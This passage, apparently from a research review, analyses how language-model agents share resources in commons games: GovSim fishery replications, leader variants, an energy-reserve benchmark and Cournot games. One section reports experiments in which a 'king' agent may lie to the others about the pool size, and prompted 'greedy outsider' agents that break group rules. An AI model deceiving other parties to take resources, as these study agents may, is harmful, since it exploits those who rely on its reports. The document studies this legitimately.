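Gemini paid exactly its share, which was ideal when it played with copies of itself at high risk, but most of its groups failed when one partner skipped the last round. Claude paid slightly more than its share and Grok far more, so their groups could make up for the missing payment. A single Grok player was enough for a group with five Qwen players to reach the target in 25 of 30 games.

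Overpaying helps the group, but the other players get the benefit. In groups with five Grok players, Luna paid only 10.5 units, Gemini 14.6 and Claude 16.1. Claude and Gemini paid less mostly because they stopped once the pool reached 120, while Luna paid less from early on. At *p* = 0.9, the Luna player in such a group earned 30.6 units on average, and the Grok players earned 5.8 each.

### Selection in populations of 6 and 30

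The researchers used the payoffs from these games to calculate which models would spread if users copied whichever model earned more. One agent at a time compares itself with another and switches to the other's model with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the other agent's payoff advantage. New models enter rarely, so the population usually consists of a single model. The calculation gives the share of time each model dominates in the long run.

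| Risk *p* | Population of 6 | Population of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Qwen3-235B, 89% of the time | Qwen3-235B, nearly always |
| 0.5 | Qwen3-235B, 66% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, nearly always |
| 0.9 | Qwen3-235B, 47% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, nearly always |

A population of six is a single group, so all its members face the same pool and the same lottery. For any *p* below 1, whoever contributes less earns more on average than the others, even if the whole group does badly. This favours Qwen because it skips the last payment. At *p* = 0.9, the selected populations reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the model were picked at random.

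In a population of 30, agents play in randomly drawn groups, so a model that makes its group miss the target also falls behind agents in other groups. Suppose one Qwen agent enters a population of Gemini agents at *p* = 0.9. In its own group, it earns 9.5 and each Gemini agent earns 9.2, so it would be ahead in a population of six. In a population of 30, a Gemini agent is grouped with the Qwen agent in only 5 of 29 cases and otherwise earns 20, so it averages about 18.1, almost twice what Qwen earns. Gemini agents earn more on average than the Qwen agent once the population reaches seven at *p* = 0.9, or eight at *p* = 0.5. At *p* = 0.1, missing the target lowers payoffs too little to put Qwen behind, and it wins in populations of both six and 30 with a payoff of 19.5, far below the attainable 36.

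The winner also depends on which models are available. Without Qwen, Luna leads in the population of six at all three risks. When selection is a tenth as strong, no model dominates that population more than 34% of the time. The calculation assumes that each model behaves as it did under the standard prompt, but the share of Qwen players that paid nothing in the last round ranged from 41% to 100% across the prompts that the researchers tried.

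## Fishery-type simulations in which agents can talk

In the games described so far, agents learned about one another mainly from past moves. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) also let agents negotiate. Researchers have since produced several replications and variants of their simulation, GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation).

### The monthly cycle

In the main scenario, five copies of one model play fishermen on a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, every agent privately chooses a catch, anywhere from nothing to the whole stock. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish one ton at a time, at random. The program then announces each agent's catch, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. At the end of the month, the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below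 5 tons, the lake collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 per agent, because the remaining 50 tons double back to 100. If each agent takes 12, only 40 tons remain, so the next month starts with 80 and the sustainable catch falls to 8 each.

The other two scenarios use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds send flocks to a shared pasture, and in the other, factory owners pollute a river.

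### When restraint is an equilibrium

If the agents know that month 12 is the last, the only equilibrium outcome is collapse in month 1, as in the four-player stock game with a known end. A ton left in the lake becomes at most two tons, and an agent that expects everyone to empty the lake next month would get at most a fifth of that, or 0.4 tons. Each agent gets 20 tons in this equilibrium, compared with 120 if everyone takes 10 a month.

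However, the prompt printed in the paper mentions no last month, and each fisherman's stated goal is to optimise his income in the long run over many months. If the game continues after each month with probability δ, a fixed catch of 10 tons each can be a Nash equilibrium. An agent whose four companions always ask for 10 can take the other 60 tons at once, which empties the lake, or take 10 a month for as long as the game continues. Taking 10 a month is at least as good if δ is at least 5/6, meaning the game lasts six months or more on average. The companions don't need to threaten anything, because emptying the lake already ends the agent's future catch. If someone takes even one extra ton in month 1 and everyone then takes 10, the lake's shortfall from 100 tons doubles every month and the lake runs dry in month 7.

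Emptying the lake in month 1 is still an equilibrium for any δ, because when the others ask for everything, an agent that asks for less only leaves them more fish.

A more forgiving policy, in which agents let a depleted lake recover, is not an equilibrium. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, calculated the best policy for all agents to share in a version of this fishery where each agent can catch up to 50 tons a month and values a ton caught next month at 0.9 of a ton caught now. Under their rules, each agent following this policy takes 10 tons from a full lake and nothing when stocks are very low. A defector can exploit this by taking 50 tons in month 1, nothing for the next two months while the lake regrows, and 10 tons in month 4, when the others take 5 each. By repeating this cycle, it catches 180 tons over 12 months, while each of the others catches 45.

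Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained simple learning programs, not language models, to maximise their own catches in this fishery. Five such programs asked for an average of 48 tons each from a full lake and emptied it in the first month. Self-interested learners can therefore end up at the bad equilibrium even when they value the future enough to make a fixed quota stable.

### The original results

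Piatti and colleagues ran each of fifteen models five times in each of three scenarios. Only four models kept the resource going for 12 months in more than one of their 15 runs.

| Survival rate (%) | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 40 | 53.3 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 60 | 80 | 0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20.0 |

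GPT-4 survived once, and the remaining models never did. Most of them exhausted the resource in the first month. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

The incentives are the same in all three scenarios, so they can't explain the differences in results. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture and the river are harder because an agent has to keep track of two quantities, such as sheep and grass, instead of one.

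Agents in surviving groups were also not necessarily playing an equilibrium. GPT-4o's groups survived every fishery run, but each agent caught only 71 tons in a year. Together, the agents took about 30 tons a month when they could have taken 50 without shrinking the next month's stock. Any one of them could have taken about 20 tons more each month, so catching so little was a best response only if they expected the others to retaliate.

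### Communication and "what if everyone did this?"

Removing discussion from the four best models' runs raised the share of catches above the sustainable level by about 22 percentage points. Groups without discussion lasted about one month less on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the fishery, none of the four models survived for a shorter time without discussion. GPT-4o's groups lasted the full 12 months either way, although about 32% of their catches exceeded the sustainable level without discussion, compared with less than 1% with it. In the pollution scenario, GPT-4o's groups lasted 2.4 months without discussion and 9.2 months with it.

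Agents mostly used the discussion to agree on limits. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo classify the messages. It labelled 54% as negotiation, 45% as information, and only 1% as a category covering excuses and punishment, so the agents seldom made the kind of threat that sustains cooperation in standard theory.

A second experiment added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that if everyone caught more than a certain number of tons, the fish population would shrink next month. The researchers called this universalization, after the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. The added sentence lengthened survival by four months on average. In the fishery, Claude-3 Haiku, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B went from never surviving to always surviving.

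But the sentence also gives the agents the sustainable catch as a number, so they don't have to calculate it. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) compared this sentence with other prompts and concluded that most of the improvement came from the number, not the moral principle. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

### What the replications found

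*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario with a few runs per model and added newer models.

| Model | Survival rate | Tons per agent | Survival rate with universalization | Tons per agent with universalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 120 | 100% | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 119 | 100% | 120 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 71 | 100% | 116 |
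| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 20 | 100% | 120 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 29 | 100% | 89 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 23 | 100% | 74 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 23 | 100% | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 26 | 33% | 61 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 27 | 0% | 51 |

GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 took almost exactly 10 tons per agent each month. Unlike GPT-4o's more cautious play, this matches the equilibrium with fixed quotas.

The original claim that only the largest models succeed has not held up. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, 2025) largely reproduced it for the original models, but found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio et al. then found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with only 14 billion parameters, could sustain the resource. Van Erven and colleagues also report that explicit limits in the prompt greatly helped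 older models, and that newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied.

Success in a familiar game might come from memory. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* that when a benchmark ties rewards directly to actions, models may repeat strategies from their training data instead of working them out. This would matter most for recent models, which may have seen descriptions of GovSim itself in training.

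### Self-interest, miscalculation or lack of agreement

Piatti and colleagues gave each model short tests of separate skills, with 150 problems per test. One test asked for a catch without group discussion and counted any sustainable catch as correct. Two others asked for the largest sustainable catch per fisherman, and only one of these stated that all fishermen catch the same amount.

| Fishery | Chose a sustainable catch | Calculated the limit, equal catches stated | Calculated the limit, equal catches not stated | Survival rate | Survival rate with universalization |
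|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3 Haiku | 0% | 9% | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4% | 100% | 76% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen-110B | 45% | 94% | 66% | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Haiku could not calculate the limit but succeeded once the prompt supplied it. Llama-3-70B could calculate the limit when asked but almost never applied it when choosing a catch. It seems to have failed because it did not do the calculation unless asked.

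Neither pattern looks like deliberate self-interest. The universalization sentence changes no payoffs, so an agent that knew the sustainable catch and chose to exceed it would have no new reason to stop. However, the sentence gives all five agents the same number before they have spoken. This may help them coordinate, or they may copy the number, as models did with the pre-filled suggestions in the one-round commons game.

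Across models, the score for choosing a sustainable catch accounted for 92% of the variation in average survival time (R² = 0.92). More capable models tend to do better on both measures, so this does not show that the skill caused longer survival. The test also involves almost the same decision as the simulation.

When GPT-4o-mini failed in Curvo and colleagues' runs, each agent always caught exactly 20 tons in the first month. If the agents had asked for more, the random allocation would probably have produced unequal catches, so they seem to have asked for a fifth of the stock each, as if dividing the fish fairly without allowing for regrowth. The payoff is the same as in the selfish equilibrium, but a selfish agent would have asked for more, because that could only have increased its share.

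These groups also had no chance to agree on anything, because the first harvest comes before the first discussion. The table below shows how much this matters in Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups. Its third column assumes that each DeepSeek-V3 agent takes 10 tons in month 1 and each GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20.

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Tons at the start of month 2 | Survival rate |
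|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 80 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 60 | 33% |
| 2 | 3 | 40 | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 0% |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

In the groups that lasted long enough, GPT-4o-mini agents reduced their catches after the DeepSeek agents proposed a limit, such as 10 tons each. When necessary, the DeepSeek agents took less than their share to let the lake recover. This forgiving behaviour helps when a partner has made a mistake, but a determined defector could exploit it. This approach did not always work, and groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average.

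The wording of the scenario matters too. Curvo and colleagues kept the same mathematics but replaced the fish with household trash that the agents had to remove. In this version, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini all survived every run without any extra prompt. Some groups discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. Perhaps the models had learned from their training data that people share chores, and applied this without working out the incentives.

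### A boss or a king

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives one agent more power than the others. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each can extract up to $30 per round, in steps of $3. What remains doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent earns $1 for every $3 it extracts, plus a quarter of what remains in the pool that round.

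In the equal version, all agents move at once. In the boss version, one agent moves last, after seeing the others' choices. In the king version, one agent also moves last but can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king tells the others how large the pool is and can lie about it.

The payoff rule makes restraint easier to sustain than in GovSim. Extracting another $3 gains an agent a net $0.25 in the current round and costs each of the others $0.75. But if no more than $60 remains, extracting that $3 also removes $6 from the next round's pool. This costs the agent $0.50 even if the next round is the last and the agents divide everything equally. So when the agents know which round is last, there is an equilibrium in which the four equal agents extract $60 in total in each of the first 11 rounds and everything in the last. The group then earns $920, compared with $1,440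 at the social optimum, which is to extract nothing.

Llama-3.3-70B's groups earned $920 in every run of the equal version. GPT-5's groups averaged $925 and o3's $929, so their high survival rates are roughly what we would expect from selfish agents that plan ahead. GPT-4o's groups earned $1,052, more than in this equilibrium. But GPT-5 scores a perfect 1 on Borah's efficiency measure and GPT-4o only 0.81, because the measure is based on what agents extract rather than what they earn.

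| Survival rate (%) | Equal agents | Boss | King | King that can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each version, and reports that unequal power lowered survival by up to 87.3%. This figure must be an average over models, since survival fell from 100% to zero for several of them.

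Early collapse usually hurts the king too. A king that takes the whole pool in round 1 earns at most $40. If the king takes nothing and the other three take $15 each, it earns $18.75 per round, or $225 over the game. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what the others left, and the pool collapsed in the first round. These kings were not serving their own interests, unless the others had left very little, in which case taking the rest might have been reasonable. In the surviving runs that Borah describes for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, as a patient selfish king would.

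Borah also finds that pools collapsed sooner under models whose bosses and kings extracted more (a correlation of −0.86). This is partly because the leader's own extraction directly shrinks the pool.

### Greedy outsiders and returned catches

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether an established group could cope with a selfish newcomer. Four agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined. The researchers' prompt described the fifth agent as wanting to make money, not caring whether the fish ran out and being willing to break rules. GPT-4o's overall survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. The whole decline came from the pasture and pollution scenarios, where survival fell to zero. The fishery survived in every run, and in one example the group persuaded the newcomer to reduce its catch.

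Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a 2026 workshop paper, one greedy outsider typically destroyed the fishery within two or three rounds, and social pressure did not prevent this. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were partial exceptions, able to restrain the outsider somewhat by talking to it.

The researchers then let agents immediately return an offender's catch to the lake by majority vote. Results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Ejecting the outsider or returning the catch later was less effective.

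The GovSim rules suggest why timing matters. If an outsider takes 60 tons while four others take 10 each, the lake is empty. Ejecting the outsider then does not bring back any fish, but returning the 60 tons before the fish reproduce lets the stock recover to 100 tons. If the others are certain to vote for the return, overfishing also earns nothing, so restraint can be an equilibrium even in a known last month. The costly punishment in the public goods experiments, by contrast, destroyed tokens without replacing what the group had lost.

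### Rules that agents propose and vote on

Gupta and colleagues replace open discussion with a vote. Each round, every agent proposes a rule in ordinary language, and the group adopts the one with the most votes. Agents can also give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, and they learn how well some of the others are doing. Nobody tells them how their actions lead to payoffs, so they infer this from experience.

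An agent that puts effort *e* into fishing a stock *R* catches α*eR*, where α measures fishing efficiency. The stock left after the harvest, *R*′, then grows by *rR*′(1 − *R*′/*K*), where *K* is the lake's capacity and *r* the growth rate. Growth peaks at *rK*/4, when the remaining stock is half the capacity. Each agent also consumes a fixed amount per round and starves if its savings fall below zero. With *N* agents, a steady catch can feed everyone only if each consumes no more than *rK*/(4*N*). When consumption is close to that limit, an agent that fishes too little starves, and the run counts as a collapse even if the lake is healthy.

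Gupta and colleagues first checked the design with ten simple rule-following agents, whose cooperation faded once the researchers removed punishment. They then tested language models that started with either altruistic or selfish strategies, in both rich and poor environments. The models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation, although punishment and social learning could produce cooperation in several of them.

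In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a GovSim fishery write their rules as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can penalise large catches, transfer resources or remove a member. In one version, the fishery cannot feed all five. The agents readily drafted rules to remove members, including rules that would have saved the rest of the group, but almost never passed them.

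These groups failed because they could not agree, even though some agents had found a workable solution. Voting no may be in an agent's own interest if that agent might be the one removed. However, the agents voiced ethical concerns throughout and sometimes sacrificed themselves, so self-interest is unlikely to be the only reason.

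## A shared energy reserve compared with calculated equilibria

When agents empty a lake in GovSim, the collapse alone doesn't show whether they were selfish or planned badly, because emptying it is also an equilibrium. In July 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published an experiment meant to make the two explanations easier to tell apart. They calculated that sufficiently patient, self-interested users would preserve a shared energy reserve, but groups of language models given the same reserve ran it down.

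### How the reserve works

Four copies of one model play households that generate part of their own electricity. By day, each agent has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which it can keep in its own battery or contribute to the shared reserve. At night, it needs 10 kWh. It can cut this demand by up to 3 kWh (curtailment). Its battery covers what it can, and the agent can request the rest from the reserve. If the requests exceed what the reserve holds, every agent receives the same fraction of its request. The utility grid then supplies any remaining shortfall as high-cost fallback energy.

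An agent that keeps its whole surplus is still 2.75 kWh short each night, so the four agents together need 11 kWh from the reserve. They need less on the first night because the batteries start with some charge.

The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. Each day, a reserve of *S* grows by *rS*(1 − *S*/60), which peaks at 15*r* when *S* is 30. The four main conditions differ only in *r*, which is set so that the demand of 11 kWh is 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the peak growth. Heavy use also wears the reserve slightly, lowering its capacity.

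Agents see their own meter readings, the current reserve and the regrowth expected that day. They cannot communicate or see the others' requests or a record of earlier rounds. A run lasts 24 rounds, but the agents do not know this. Each agent's goal in the prompt is to maintain its own electricity supply for as long as the run lasts. The prompt includes a warning that draining the reserve will lower its future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to cooperate or conserve the reserve.

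### Demand of 11 kWh and regrowth of 9.17

In the scarcest condition, *r* is 0.611 and the reserve regrows by at most 9.17 kWh per round, when it is half full. If the agents take 11 kWh at that level, the reserve shrinks by 1.83 kWh. A smaller reserve regrows more slowly, so the loss increases each round. Under the study's published rules, agents that keep all their surplus and request everything they still need push the reserve below half full in round 5 and empty it in round 14. An empty reserve does not regrow, so from then on each agent is short 2.75 kWh every night.

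The agents could avoid this with a small sacrifice. If each curtailed 0.6 kWh a night, their requests would total about 8.6 kWh, and the reserve would stay more than half full.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues count each kWh of fallback energy as a loss of 1 and each kWh of curtailment as a loss of 0.5 in their calculations. An agent that curtails 0.6 kWh a night therefore loses 0.3 per round, or 7.2 over 24 rounds. Agents that cover all their demand from the reserve lose nothing for 13 rounds. Over the remaining 11, each loses a total of about 28 if it relies on fallback energy, or 14 if it curtails.

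### The two benchmarks

These later losses matter less to an agent that cares less about the future. Both benchmarks value each round at γ times the round before, where γ is the future weight. With a weight of 0.95, a loss in round 14 counts about half as much as the same loss in round 1, and with a weight of 0.90 it counts about a quarter as much.

The first benchmark is a planner who chooses the policy with the highest total value for the group. A policy consists of three fractions, fixed across rounds, that determine how much an agent contributes, curtails and requests. The planner tries each fraction in steps of 0.05, which gives 9,261 policies, and applies each policy to all four agents. At a weight of 0.95, the reserve never closes a round below its most productive level under the planner's policy, so the agents could have avoided depletion.

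In the second benchmark, which the researchers call open access, each user cares only about its own supply. They look for an equilibrium in four steps:

1. They start with a few candidate policies and calculate what each earns against the others.
2. They solve this small game by repeatedly shifting weight towards the policies that earn more, until the mixture settles.
3. They search all possible fractions for a policy that would earn a single user more while the other three keep to the mixture.
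4. If the gain is larger than 5% of the user's current payoff, they add the new policy to the candidates and return to step 2. Otherwise they stop.

*A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) describes this approach, known as double oracle. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a solution to the small game also solves the full game once the best responses add nothing new. That guarantee requires an exact search for best responses, but the search Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used may miss a profitable policy.

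### What the three models did

The researchers ran each model ten times per condition. They also tested a reserve that regrows faster (*r* = 0.90) with demand raised to 16.2 kWh, which keeps the ratio at 1.2. The table shows the average reserve gap, the proportional shortfall below the most productive level. The last row is calculated from the published rules for agents that keep all their surplus and request everything they still need.

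| Reserve gap, by ratio of demand to peak regrowth | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2, fast regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 |
| Self-interested users, weight 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested users, weight 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.326 | 0.003 |
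| Self-interested users, weight 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.211 | 0.440 | 0.045 |
| Self-interested users, weight 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |
| Always covering all demand | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.716 |

Each of the three models kept the reserve healthy if and only if regrowth could match demand. For each model, every run at a ratio of 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0.

At a ratio of 1.2, 29 of the 30 runs emptied the reserve, meaning that a round ended with at most 0.5 kWh left. On average, Grok emptied it in round 14, Gemini in round 17 and GPT in round 20. The agents bore the consequences themselves, since at least 93% of each model's fallback energy came in the second half of the run.

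More reasoning effort helped only Gemini. At a ratio of 1.2, its gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. Grok's barely changed (0.576 to 0.581), and GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with high effort, the average reserve fell below its most productive level for all three models.

### Worse than the calculated equilibrium

With a future weight of 0.95, the self-interested users preserve the reserve in every condition, so the groups of models did worse than this equilibrium. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion. In the two main scarcity conditions, the benchmark produces gaps as large as the models' only at lower weights: about 0.90 for Grok, slightly higher for Gemini, at up to 0.91, and 0.91 to 0.92 for GPT. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers.

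The test with fast regrowth fits this description less well. Self-interested users with a weight of 0.90 have a gap of only 0.193 in that test, while the models' gaps were 0.630 or more. Matching those gaps would require an even lower weight, although the models and the instructions were the same.

Grok's results in all five conditions fit a simpler rule, in which agents always cover their full demand. This rule produces almost exactly Grok's gaps, and agents following it would request 1.11 times the peak regrowth over the first 12 rounds, as Grok's agents did. They would not need to weigh the present against the future. The rule also leaves the reserve healthy at ratios of 0.8 and 1.0, so a healthy reserve at those ratios does not show that agents were trying to conserve it. At a ratio of 1.0, the reserve would hold about 29.6 kWh after 24 rounds, which is slightly above the most productive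 level, but it would be falling because wear has by then reduced the peak regrowth below 11.

The GPT and Gemini agents drained the reserve more slowly than agents following the rule would have, so they must have requested less or contributed some energy. Gemini agents' early requests averaged about 13.6 kWh per round, more than they would have needed if they had kept all their surplus, so they probably contributed part of that surplus by day and drew it back at night.

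In another resource game, from Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), language-model agents decided each round whether to request one unit from a system with fixed capacity. They often did worse than if they had flipped coins. Human groups also struggle with resources that regrow. In *Behavioral patterns behind the demise of the commons*, only 2 of 31 groups harvesting a virtual forest settled at its maximum sustainable yield, and about half passed a point of no recovery or were heading towards it.

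### What constant policies leave out

The calculated users never change their three fractions, so a user that doesn't curtail while the reserve is full cannot start once it is empty. It then has to pay for 2.75 kWh of fallback energy every night, at twice the cost of curtailing. The language models could start curtailing when the reserve ran out. If Grok's agents had never curtailed at a ratio of 1.2, the group would have needed about 112 kWh of fallback energy. It used 28 kWh, so the agents must have curtailed most of the difference.

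The ability to switch may change the equilibrium. Suppose three users at a ratio of 1.2 always cover their full demand. The table shows the fourth user's total loss under three plans, with later rounds discounted by the future weight.

| The fourth user's plan | Loss, weight 0.95 | Loss, weight 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all demand, then rely on fallback energy | 27.0 | 6.4 |
| Cover all demand, then curtail | 13.5 | 3.2 |
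| Curtail 2.2 kWh every night, which saves the reserve | 22 | 11 |

The constant policies allow only the first and third plans. At a weight of 0.95, the fourth user would rather save the reserve on its own than let it run out (22 versus 27), so all users depleting the reserve is not an equilibrium. At 0.90, the fourth user would rather let the reserve run out. This is consistent with the benchmark, in which the reserve survives at 0.95 and runs out at 0.90.

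If the user can switch to curtailment when the reserve is empty, letting it run out is the better choice even at 0.95 (13.5 versus 22). Waiting until round 6 to start saving would still mean a loss of about 15. These are rough comparisons of a few plans, but they suggest that universal depletion may be a second equilibrium among patient users who can adapt. The groups clearly did worse than the conserving equilibrium that the researchers calculated, and worse than if they had all shown restraint. It is unclear whether they did worse than every Nash equilibrium of the game.

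The benchmark's approximations matter less but leave some further doubt. For example, a user with a loss of 6 might still be able to reduce it by 0.3 if it changed its policy, which is as much as it would lose by curtailing 0.6 kWh for one night. The benchmark's reserve gaps also come from a run in which all four users follow the average of the policies in the mixture. If half the policies request everything and half request nothing, the average policy requests half, and the reserve may not change as it would if the users followed different policies.

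### The hidden end

The benchmark assumes that the game never ends, but the runs stopped after 24 rounds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that depletion of the reserve began early, so a last-minute rush cannot be its main cause. The agents also did not know which round would be the last.

But not knowing when the run would end could make an agent look impatient. A future weight is mathematically equivalent to a chance of another round, so a weight of 0.95 corresponds to a game that lasts 20 rounds on average, and weights of 0.90 to 0.92 correspond to 10 to 12.5 rounds. A self-interested agent that valued every round equally but guessed that the run would last about ten rounds would behave like the benchmark at 0.90. The prompt gave agents no basis for a better guess. Stating the chance of another round, as in *CoopEval* and *The Memory Curse*, would remove this ambiguity.

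### Short-sightedness or misunderstanding

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that limited planning, a partial understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could produce the same depletion, so they do not treat the matching weights as estimates of the models' patience.

Direct tests provide little evidence that language models are generally impatient. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that models choosing between earlier and later rewards discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. GPT-5.4 Mini was among the few models that almost always made choices consistent with a stated deadline, while smaller models often picked a reward that would arrive too late. However, such choices may not reflect a stable discount factor. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models'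 choices did not vary with the delay and size of the reward as standard discounting requires.

Another plausible explanation is that the agents misunderstood how the reserve regrows, partly because the prompt describes regrowth as "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". That is true only while the reserve is more than half full. Below that level, regrowth falls as the reserve shrinks. At a ratio of 1.2, a reserve of 10 kWh grows by 5.1 kWh a day, compared with 9.17 at 30 kWh. An agent that took the description literally would expect a depleted reserve to recover quickly. The prompt shows the expected regrowth for the current day, but agents have no record of earlier days, so they cannot see it declining.

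People can overuse a resource even when they do not share it. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, each managed a simulated fish stock alone. They built up 60% too much fishing capacity on average and reduced the stock to 15% below its optimal level, probably because they misjudged how it would respond. But a sole user's mistakes do not always lead to collapse. In an experiment by Djiguemde and colleagues, most students who managed a groundwater stock alone did not follow the optimal path, but only 6 of 200 ended with a stock below 10, from a starting level of 15.

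The energy study has no such test with a single user. If one agent controlled all four households and still emptied the reserve, a conflict of interest between agents could not be the cause. If it preserved the reserve, misunderstanding would be a less likely explanation for the group's failure. Short tests of whether each model can predict the next day's regrowth would also help, because Piatti and colleagues attributed most collapses in GovSim to models' inability to reason about the long-term effects of their actions.

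All these results also come from a single prompt, and other prompts might produce more restraint. *Theory of Scene* (2026) has agents work out how their roles overlap and whether they are competing for the same resource before they act. In an example from the GovSim fishery, five agents reasoning this way each took the sustainable 10 tons in the first month, although none had proposed a limit. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate instead of converging to a Nash equilibrium when the prompt covered several rounds and presented the game as one in which everyone could gain.

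The energy study excluded memory and communication, which may also matter. In preliminary runs of *MASTOC-LLM*, a simulated commons whose players included GPT-5.4-mini, the resource still collapsed, but the timing depended on how much agents could remember and whether they could talk.

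## Repeated bidding and production games

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang had agents play two games with equilibria simple enough to calculate by hand. They gave some agents specific advice, whereas the agents in the energy study received none on how to share the reserve. The agents ran mainly on Google's Gemini Pro. In one game, they bid for shares of a fixed capacity, such as network bandwidth. In the other, a Cournot game, each agent chose a quantity, and a higher total lowered what everyone earned per unit.

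### The commons example with b = 15

In the Cournot game, agent *i* chooses a quantity x_i and earns bx_i − x_iX, where X is the total quantity and *b* is what a unit is worth to the agent. This equals x_i(b − X), the payoff from the simple commons example with a resource of size *b* instead of 1. The reported run had two agents and *b* = 15.

An agent's best reply is again half of what the other agent leaves, so the only Nash equilibrium of one round is 5 each. The group's payoff is X(15 − X), where X is the agents' total, and it is highest when X is 7.5, or 3.75 each.

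| Two agents, one round | Agent 1 produces | Agent 2 produces | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Social optimum | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.125 | 28.125 |
| Agent 2 leaves the optimum | 3.75 | 5.625 | 21.1 | 31.6 |

If each round led to another with a probability of at least 9/17 (about 0.53), the threat of returning to an output of 5 would make joint restraint an equilibrium. But the printed Cournot prompt states the number of rounds, so by backward induction both agents should produce 5 in every round.

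### The path from 5 to 3.75

Both agents began with an output of 5. In round 2, agent 1 cut its output to 4 while agent 2 stayed at 5. This lowered agent 1's payoff by only 1 point and raised agent 2's from 25 to 30. Over the next two rounds, agent 1 went down to 3.75 and agent 2 to 4, and by round 5 both produced 3.75.

The researchers then made agent 2 produce 5.625, the best reply to 3.75. Agent 1 responded by raising its output to 5. When they next made agent 2 produce only 2.5, agent 1 went back to 3.75.

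Cooperation also faded as the end approached. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round the other produced 5.25, which is the best reply to 4.5. The earlier cooperation departs from backward induction, but the agents did not know each other's payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that such uncertainty can support cooperation in a long game, although ten rounds may be too few for their result to apply.

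### The weight on the other agent's payoff

Yao and colleagues summarise these moves with a weight θ. They suppose that agent 1 maximises its own payoff plus θ times agent 2's. Its output x_1 is then the best choice when

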